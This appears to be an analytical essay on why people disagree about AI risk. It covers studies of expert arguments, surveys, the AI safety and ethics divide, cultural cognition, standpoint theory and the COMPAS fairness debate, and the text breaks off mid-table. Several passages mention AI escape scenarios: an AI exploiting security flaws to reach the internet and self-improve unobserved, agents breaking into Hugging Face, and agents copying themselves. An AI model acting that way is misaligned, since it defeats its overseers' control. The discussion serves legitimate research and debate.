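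Two doctoral students checked the second step by extracting arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewing what the models had extracted. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

The students did not check how the models classified the clashes or chose the roots, so the evidence for those steps is that the models mostly agreed. On existential risk, when the first two models found the same clash, they gave it the same label 85% of the time. Both matched the final decision about roots 72.5% of the time. This agreement is respectable, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, so a human check would be stronger evidence.

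The next table shows each kind's share of the roots, with its share of all the premises in the paired arguments in brackets. The two shares would be about the same if speakers were equally likely to disagree about each premise.

| Kind | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
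| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |

On existential risk, causes and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, while values account for 11.1%. Guests talked a lot about current facts but rarely disagreed about them.

These results rest on 7,477 pairs of arguments, but the pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one guest's argument can appear in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. Causes exceed their expected share by somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points, and forecasts exceed theirs by between 11 and 19.

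The finding about values is more fragile because it depends on the models' judgments about which clashes are roots, which no human checked. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold when they count every clash instead of only the roots, but their appendix shows an exception. Values make up 16.1% of all the clashes over existential risk, almost exactly the expected 16.6%. They fall short only among the roots, because the models judged many of the clashes over values to be derivative. The models may well be right, since someone who thinks AI can't escape human control will naturally think precautions are a waste.

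### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues' main example of a dispute about existential risk is between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who gave separate interviews. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to improve gradually, so developers will build systems as clever as a cat first and add safeguards as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. He also expects many organisations to have powerful AI, and thinks the good systems can fight any that go rogue. He argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.

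Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control over superintelligent AI, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, while it rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people. A single failure could cause human extinction, leaving no chance to try again.

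The models found seven clashes between these arguments and identified three as roots:

- **A forecast.** Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **A cause.** Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **A fact.** Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no recovery?

The other four clashes depend on the forecast. They include whether safeguards can make AI obedient, and whether jet engines or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is "not a clash of values", because both men treat extinction as unacceptable.

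This makes the dispute much easier to follow, but the labels obscure some of its difficulty. The third root is called a fact, but historical records couldn't settle it. The reference class problem arises again here, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the whole history of technology and still disagree about whether AI belongs with past inventions.

The two conclusions are also less opposed than they look. An airline can manage the risk of a crash without guaranteeing that no plane will ever crash, and AI could likewise be manageable without being permanently safe. LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other only if "manageable" requires something close to a guarantee. Even if they settled all three roots of their disagreement and agreed that the chance of extinction was one in a thousand, one could call that risk manageable and the other could call it reckless. They would then disagree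 about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values even if both think extinction is terrible.

### Jobs and artificial companions

In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Guests disagreed mainly about whether AI will create new jobs to replace the old ones, as earlier technologies did. Some of these disputes should become easier to settle as employment data come in.

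Evidence won't settle some disagreements about AI risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate many jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether the change is desirable overall, and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms. Better economics could answer the first two questions, which are causal, but leave the other two open.

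Disagreements are more often rooted in values and definitions when the subject is human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute results like these. He thinks real human contact is preferable, so a machine that made people feel less lonely could still be a poor substitute for a friend. The models classified every disagreement between Kuyda and Huberman as one about values.

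The evidence for this contrast is weak. Values account for 29.6% of the roots in this debate, compared with an expected 25.6%, and definitions account for 10.4%, compared with an expected 4.1%. Neither excess is statistically significant, because the debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The true excess for values could be anywhere from −9 to +17 percentage points.

The two topics differ more clearly in how often the two sides contradicted each other. In 82% of the pairs on existential risk, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, compared with only 26% of the pairs on relationships. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions are often answering different questions. One chatbot can comfort a lonely widower while another exploits a teenager's trust, so describing one case doesn't deny the other.

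The results also depend on which debates are included. *Why They Disagree*, the working paper that preceded this study, covered only existential risk and jobs, and it reported no significant disagreement about moral values. Disagreement about values became prominent once the researchers added relationships as a topic. It might be even more prominent in debates about bias and fairness, but the podcast yielded only 50 conclusions on that subject, compared with 209 on existential risk. Interviews with people from the AI ethics community could produce a quite different table.

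### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Another explanation is that sceptics know less about the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters.

People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software. They expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The clusters are tendencies, and many people hold some beliefs from each. For example, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should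 be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

Those who saw AI as a tool were also less familiar with concepts from AI safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another is scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

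Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. That is plausible for some people, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works.

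Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. None of the passages had a clear effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments should have changed some minds. However, only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a few pages also doesn't make someone familiar with a field.

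Field's recruitment is a further reason for caution. About 10% of the 1,090 people emailed the survey responded, and those with strong views may have been the most willing. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and the published percentages are consistent with 8 people out of 86 who gave their occupation, so the averages for this group describe only a handful of people. Most of them came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

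How respondents are recruited can greatly affect survey estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a talk on AI risk at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the original question. The wording and dates also differed, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical.

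### Values that nobody mentions

The obvious objection to Koçak and colleagues is that people often leave their values unstated. A guest who says that AI could kill everyone doesn't usually add that this would be bad, so a study of transcripts may find little conflict over values because the guests didn't mention them.

Koçak and colleagues have two replies. First, their method recovers unstated premises. The models judged that speakers had left 42.5% of the value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind, but the analysis still included them. Second, an adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, who had months to make their values explicit, reached a similar finding.

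The first reply works for values that an argument needs to make sense. If a guest says that automation will increase inequality and therefore calls for an emergency plan, a model can supply the missing premise that inequality is harmful. But many conclusions about existential risk are descriptive, such as the claim that superintelligence would escape control, and an argument for that claim needs no premise about what is good. The speaker's values may have affected how much evidence they wanted before believing it, but the model can't recover those values from the argument because no premise is missing.

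Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, so these end up under other headings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, dismisses arguments about existential risk as speculation because they make no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself unobserved. The models classified their main disagreement as factual, but Koçak and colleagues comment that it is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence".

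One part of that dispute has since become easier to judge, because the Hugging Face break-in resembled an early step in Yudkowsky's sequence. This shows that at least some of the argument was testable. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which the AI becomes clever enough to kill everyone.

Some guests didn't even share the value that seems safest to assume, that biological humans should survive. Four optimistic speakers took comfort in the idea that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died out. Pessimists who fear that AI will replace us consider a similar future a disaster.

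Values also become more visible when people argue about what to do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario "AI 2027", disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Four are mainly about forecasts and causes, such as how slowly advanced AI will spread and whether people could control it without aligning it. The other two are that society can give low priority to "speculative" risks and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Forecasting alone can't settle those two, because they depend on how much evidence society should require before it takes precautions.

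### Do frameworks work through causes?

Koçak and colleagues' results count against the popular idea that optimists and pessimists mainly want different things. But the two groups may still reason from different pictures of how the world works. Values are only one part of a framework, so assessments of AI risk could depend on frameworks even if values are a minor source of dispute.

There is good evidence for that possibility. Koçak and colleagues listed the causal stories that guests told about existential risk and found that optimists tend to treat AI as something people design, so its makers can anticipate and control what it does. Pessimists tend to treat it as something that emerges from a process its makers don't fully understand. Field found much the same pair of ideas, tools and agents, using a different method and a different group of people.

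These pictures influence how people read new evidence. Someone who thinks like LeCun could see the Hugging Face break-in as a failure that people noticed, studied and began to repair, which is how engineering normally improves. Someone who thinks like Yampolskiy could see it as a demonstration that isolation fails once agents are capable enough. They could read the same report and shift their views in opposite directions, as Ruth and Omar did in response to the spotless safety record.

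An objectivist can accept all this and still be encouraged. A causal assumption is either true or false, and people can test it in a way they can't test a preference. If the disputes are mostly causal, evidence should gradually reduce framework dependence, whereas a conflict of values might survive any amount of research. This is a reason to prefer specific causal questions to arguments about P(doom). But evidence can settle even a purely causal disagreement, like Ruth and Omar's, only if both sides accept the tests in advance.

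The podcast can't show exactly how much of the disagreement comes from frameworks, because the guests spoke up to eight years apart and did not all have the same evidence. Dalio spoke in 2019 and Altman in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the causal disagreements may have arisen only because the guests had seen different technology.

### Does disagreement show that the field is immature?

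Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, instead see the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They estimate that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that nuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. But of the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

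Yudkowsky and Soares add that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because people who don't understand a technology can't build a dangerous version of it. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near making a bomb. They consider AI an exception because developers "grow" their models through training, without understanding what happens inside. They compare this to physicists who have somehow learned to grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about how they work. They concede that disagreement alone doesn't establish that AI will kill us, and advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

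The comparison with the Manhattan Project is unfair as it stands. Almost everyone agrees that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, but experts who understood the weapons well have disagreed for decades about whether one will happen. The equivalent question about AI is whether a hostile superintelligence would be catastrophic, and LeCun might well agree that it would be.

A better comparison is the runaway chain reaction that Rudner mentioned. Whether one would occur was a question about how the device would behave, and physicists could address it with calculations their colleagues could check. Nobody can yet do the same for whether a much more capable AI would stay under control. Yudkowsky and Soares are right on this narrower point, and even Narayanan and Kapoor agree.

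Still, the amount of disagreement is a poor measure of a field's maturity. Economists have studied technology and employment for two centuries, yet forecasts and causes make up about 86% of the roots of disagreement in the podcast's debate about jobs. Part of that disagreement must come from uncertainty about AI itself, but experts in mature fields can also disagree about something new.

Agreement can be just as misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement may mostly reflect that shared material and does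 not show that they have a mature theory of AI risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that many of the scientists who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. That may be true of some, but sceptics have given reasons. Koçak and colleagues catalogue 38 optimistic lines of causal argument about existential risk and 32 pessimistic ones, though several of the optimistic ones are weak and many come from a single speaker.

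If the field is immature, the pessimists' theories are immature too. Ignorance makes both very low and very high estimates of P(doom) harder to defend, but it isn't evidence that either is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the lack of consensus should worry people, but how much it should worry them depends on how much danger they will accept.

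## How do a person's field, culture and social position affect which dangers they see?

Optimists and pessimists about AI often start from different pictures of how it works, perhaps partly because they learned about it in different places. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that where he studied had a similar influence on his own beliefs. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard, and at Oxford he came to believe that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Most Oxford philosophers of his generation believed this and most at Harvard didn't, although both groups knew the arguments on each side. In a 2000 book, Cohen concluded that he would probably have rejected the idea if he had gone to Harvard. This bothered him because his choice of university had nothing to do with whether the idea was true.

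### AI safety and AI ethics

Someone who wants to protect people from AI could spend a career testing whether models deceive their supervisors, or measuring whether hiring software treats women fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how much the research communities behind these two kinds of work have to do with each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them straight from labs and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement:

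| Mode | Discusses the other field | Combines their concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of the papers fall under disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition work in fog gets the same low scores as one whose author thinks AI ethics is a waste of time. The figure shows that researchers in each field mostly leave the other field out of their papers, and some of that is ordinary specialisation.

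Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack, and others that talk of future catastrophe hides the harm AI is already doing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers complain that existential risk diverts money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now, while safety researchers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on. This difference may help explain the asymmetry, because researchers who think a rival field is harming people have more reason to attack it than those who find it vague and can ignore it.

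The evidence for this asymmetry comes from only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded social media and forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, so the count may omit many of their attacks.

The two fields share more problems than their reputations suggest. Both study misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, ways of teaching human values to machines, and why an AI system produced a particular output. On that last problem, ethics researchers often want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three-quarters on each side discussed how to support a claim that a system is safe. Cooperation on engineering is much rarer. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, or how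 well a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar conditions, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

The small categories depend heavily on the language model's judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were. Only 100 of the papers they checked were a random sample of those classified as disengaged. If 1% of all the papers in that group were misclassified, the other categories would be missing about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation category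 contains.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the same divide through co-authorship, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each author as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

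They also conclude that contact between the fields depends dangerously on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure is still 86.4% when the group labels are shuffled among authors. Academic networks commonly depend on a few prolific collaborators, and this one would even without the divide.

The labels also make the field look more divided than it is. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields. McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, similarly describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides.

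Researchers' training may affect what they accept as evidence as well as what they study. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of human subjects are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less than researchers from other backgrounds did, and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so the gap could be wider among researchers who don't attend such events.

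A preference for technical methods can hide a danger. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, a field that developed ways for software to show the reasons for its outputs, assuming this would help people make better decisions. When researchers tested the explanations on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the software and make worse decisions. Work on the software alone would not have revealed this. A preference for studying users can also hide dangers, since interviews are a poor way to find a backdoor in a model's code.

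### The cultural theory of risk

In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so people pick out the ones that fit their view of how society should work. If this is right, people's fears about quite different hazards should vary together, as *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out. Someone who distrusts industry may fear both nuclear power and climate change, although the two involve very different physics.

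The legal scholar Dan Kahan turned this into a theory, cultural cognition, that researchers could test with surveys. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. They measured worldviews on two scales. One ran from hierarchy to equality, with statements about reducing inequalities between rich and poor. The other ran from individualism to communitarianism, with statements about whether government should limit people's choices for the good of society. Participants also took tests of scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

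Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The gap was larger among people who did well on the tests, whereas it should have been smaller if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores were associated with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power was also larger among people with higher scores.

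Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable for each individual. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may lose friends, as may a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to find support for what their friends believe. But this harms everyone when a whole public reasons this way, because it is slow to agree about real dangers.

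In an earlier experiment by Kahan's team, participants judged an imaginary expert whose credentials stayed the same but whose opinion varied. When he said climate change was a high risk, 87% of those on the left and 23% of those on the right considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, according to Pacific Standard. When he said the risk was low, the figures were 47% and 86%. The Journalist's Resource reports a similar split, 80% to 23%, over an expert who said that carrying concealed guns was very risky.

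### Motives or background beliefs?

The 2012 survey found a large gap between worldviews, but its finding about knowledge is weak. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. Later experiments by Kahan's team seemed to show more directly that people who are good with numbers misread data that clash with their politics. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science on such effects "hardly settled" and lists five studies that failed to find them, including one that tried to fix the problems with earlier replications. The worldview questions are also a weakness, because asking whether government should limit people's choices comes close to asking about climate policy.

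Even if the results hold, they may not show that people are protecting their group's beliefs. Davies's *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism* gives another explanation, in which people on the left and right start with different background beliefs, so it is rational for them to reach different conclusions.

Bayes' rule shows how this could produce the results of the expert experiment. Suppose Anna only wants to know the truth, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a stranger with good credentials is a reliable expert. She expects a reliable expert to be right about climate risk 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. She is already 90% sure that the risk is high. If the stranger says it is high, her confidence in him should rise to 62%. If he says it is low, it should fall to 26%. Someone who also only wants to know the truth, but is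 90% sure that the risk is low, should do the opposite, so the two would trust different experts.

Kahan also rejects the idea that cultural cognition is a defect. The Cultural Cognition Project's *The cultural certification of truth in the Liberal Republic of Science* calls it "an integral component of human rationality". Nobody can check most scientific claims personally, so people have to work out whom to believe, usually with the help of others they know. This works well on most subjects, but it goes wrong when people's answers to a factual question come to signal which group they belong to.

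### Does the pattern hold for AI?

If fears about AI follow the same pattern as fears about climate change, egalitarians should worry about AI making big companies more powerful, and individualists should worry about regulation. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers some support for this, citing a 2023 finding that individualists have more positive attitudes to AI.

Differences in worldview don't fully explain how concern about AI varies by party in the United States. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Two years earlier, Republicans were more worried, by 59% to 46%. If stable worldviews were driving these fears, the same party should have been more worried throughout.

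Republicans and Democrats differ much more in whom they trust on AI than in how concerned they are about it. In another 2025 survey by Pew, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt the US government's ability to regulate AI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which suggests that people were partly reacting to who was in charge.

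There is still a lot of agreement across party lines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concludes from a national survey that AI "is not a polarized issue", although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In an Annenberg survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with little difference between parties. This could change, because *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow existing political divides in North America.

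These surveys are an imperfect test of cultural theory because party isn't the same as worldview. Kahan and colleagues found that people with different worldviews disagreed about climate change more than party and ideology alone would predict, so a survey that measured worldviews directly might show a clearer pattern for AI.

Expectations of AI also differ by age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, although younger adults use chatbots much more.

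Differences between countries are larger. *Who lets AI take over?* (2026) found that people's willingness to hand socially important roles to AI differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, after adjusting for the study's other predictors. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers. The results supported their prediction that national differences in fear would depend on which human qualities people thought a job required and whether they thought AI could have them. People in two countries might therefore agree about how often an AI judge makes mistakes but disagree about whether a judge needs a conscience.

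The pattern holds only loosely for AI. Nationality, age and politics affect what people fear and whom they trust, but the American public hasn't split into two camps that see opposite dangers. Surveys of the public show little about experts, who have read more of the evidence.

### Standpoint theory

On Kahan's account, social position mostly gets in the way of seeing dangers clearly. Standpoint theory holds that it can also help. The theory has its roots in Marx's view that workers can understand how a factory treats people better than its owner can, and feminist philosophers developed it from the 1970s onwards. They usually make three claims:

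1. What people know depends partly on their social position.
2. On some subjects, people with less power have an advantage, because they bear costs that more powerful people never notice.
3. The advantage isn't automatic. People have to earn a standpoint by thinking critically about their situation, usually together with others.

The American philosopher Sandra Harding built an account of objectivity on these claims. She argued that ordinary scientific criticism catches biases that only some researchers have, but misses those they all share. Her remedy, "strong objectivity", was to begin research from the lives of people outside the dominant group, and to examine the researchers' own assumptions as critically as their data. She wanted more objectivity than the value-free ideal requires. Her method adds frameworks that are likely to lack a mistake all the existing ones share.

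The best example in AI comes from facial analysis. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software didn't detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They found that two widely used collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so they assembled a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Africa and Europe. Microsoft's program classified 93.7% of these faces correctly, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

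Buolamwini's position helped her notice a problem that the developers had missed and that their usual test photographs would have hidden. But the evidence doesn't depend on her position, because anyone could run the same photographs through the same programs and count the errors. An objectivist can therefore welcome this as a case where social position led to a discovery and ordinary measurement confirmed it. Harding could reply that the measurement only happened because somebody outside the usual group decided what to measure.

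The main objection to standpoint theory is that a social position doesn't guarantee insight. People who share a position often disagree, and people can suffer a harm without being able to see its cause. If a hiring algorithm unfairly rejects a woman, she knows only that she didn't get the job. Someone has to compare thousands of applications to discover the bias, and the person best placed to do that may be a well-paid engineer at the company. Standpoint theorists can answer that they never claimed the advantage was automatic. But outsiders then need a way to tell who has earned a standpoint, and if they check whether a person's claims are true, they are relying mostly on evidence rather than on the person's standpoint.

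The theory also helps less with dangers that nobody has experienced. People whom facial recognition software has misidentified know something about its dangers, but no group has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI. The theory still gives assessors a good reason to ask affected people which harms to look for, because later calculations can't correct for a harm left off the list.

### From the origin of a belief to its truth

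People arguing about AI often treat an opponent's background as if it refuted the opponent's claims. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but later experiments showed that he was right.

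Origins can still matter. Philosophers call an argument that uses them to undermine a belief a debunking argument, and a careful one goes like this:

1. Something, such as a salary, causes a person to hold a belief.
2. It would have caused the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. So the fact that this person holds the belief is little or no evidence for it.

The argument doesn't show that the belief is false. It only removes one reason for thinking it true, and any independent evidence is unaffected.

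Staff at AI companies are an obvious group to suspect of bias, because their pay often depends on people trusting their products. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The outsider also expects an employee to call the model safe 99% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it is dangerous. If the employee calls it safe, the outsider's estimate of the chance of danger should fall only to 18.5%. If the employee calls it dangerous, the estimate should rise to 71%, because an employee would hardly ever say that about a safe model.

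The second figure is based on the assumption that companies don't gain from frightening people. Khlaaf thinks they sometimes do, because a frightening product looks powerful. If so, an employee's warnings also deserve less weight. But a critic who dismisses every reassurance as salesmanship and every warning as hype can't learn anything from what the company says, and needs outside tests to find out whether the model is dangerous. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, and a detailed report that others can check is useful whatever its author's motives.

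Critics of AI safety researchers often point to their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace the debate about existential risk partly to longtermist thinkers and Silicon Valley figures. They also criticize the content of the papers, objecting for instance that some authors simply assume an out-of-control AI would be conscious. That objection counts against those papers whoever wrote them, but it is weaker against arguments that don't mention consciousness, such as the concern that an AI agent might copy itself to other computers.

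The part about origins is weaker. Caring about the far future could lead someone to study extinction, but it doesn't change how likely extinction is. Bareis and colleagues also include Marc Andreessen among the proponents who spread alarm, although he dismisses arguments about existential risk as speculation. But the social ties are a reason to give less weight to agreement among safety researchers. If a hundred of them learned the same arguments from the same few books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the conclusion separately. People who already fear AI are also more likely to enter the field, so its average opinion partly reflects who joined.

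The same test applies to critics of AI safety. Researchers who study present harms also depend on grants and public interest in their subject, and learn from one another. Someone who dismisses loss of control mainly because billionaires talk about it is relying on something unrelated to whether people can control AI. However, many critics give reasons that don't depend on who holds the view. One is that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems lack, though this argument has become weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

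People's jobs can shape their beliefs by exposing them to relevant facts, which is a reason to trust those beliefs more. A researcher may worry about safeguards because she has spent ten years getting past them, and a welfare lawyer may worry about automated decisions because he sees the people they hurt. If the safeguards had held, or the decisions had been fair, they would probably worry less. But the lawyer sees only the cases that went wrong, so he knows more about how such systems fail than about how often they do.

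## Are ethical judgements of AI systems bound to a moral theory or a culture?

Knowing how often a system goes wrong doesn't always settle whether it is unfair. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair for the same defendants in Broward County, Florida.

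Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records and found that both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe had found that, among people with high-risk scores, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend.

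Chouldechova then proved that the two findings were connected. Four quantities describe how such a program performs for a group of people:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

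They always obey this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend. The second is the number of false alarms for each correct flag, and the third is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Suppose a program has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people each, but half of group A reoffend and a fifth of group B do.

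| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
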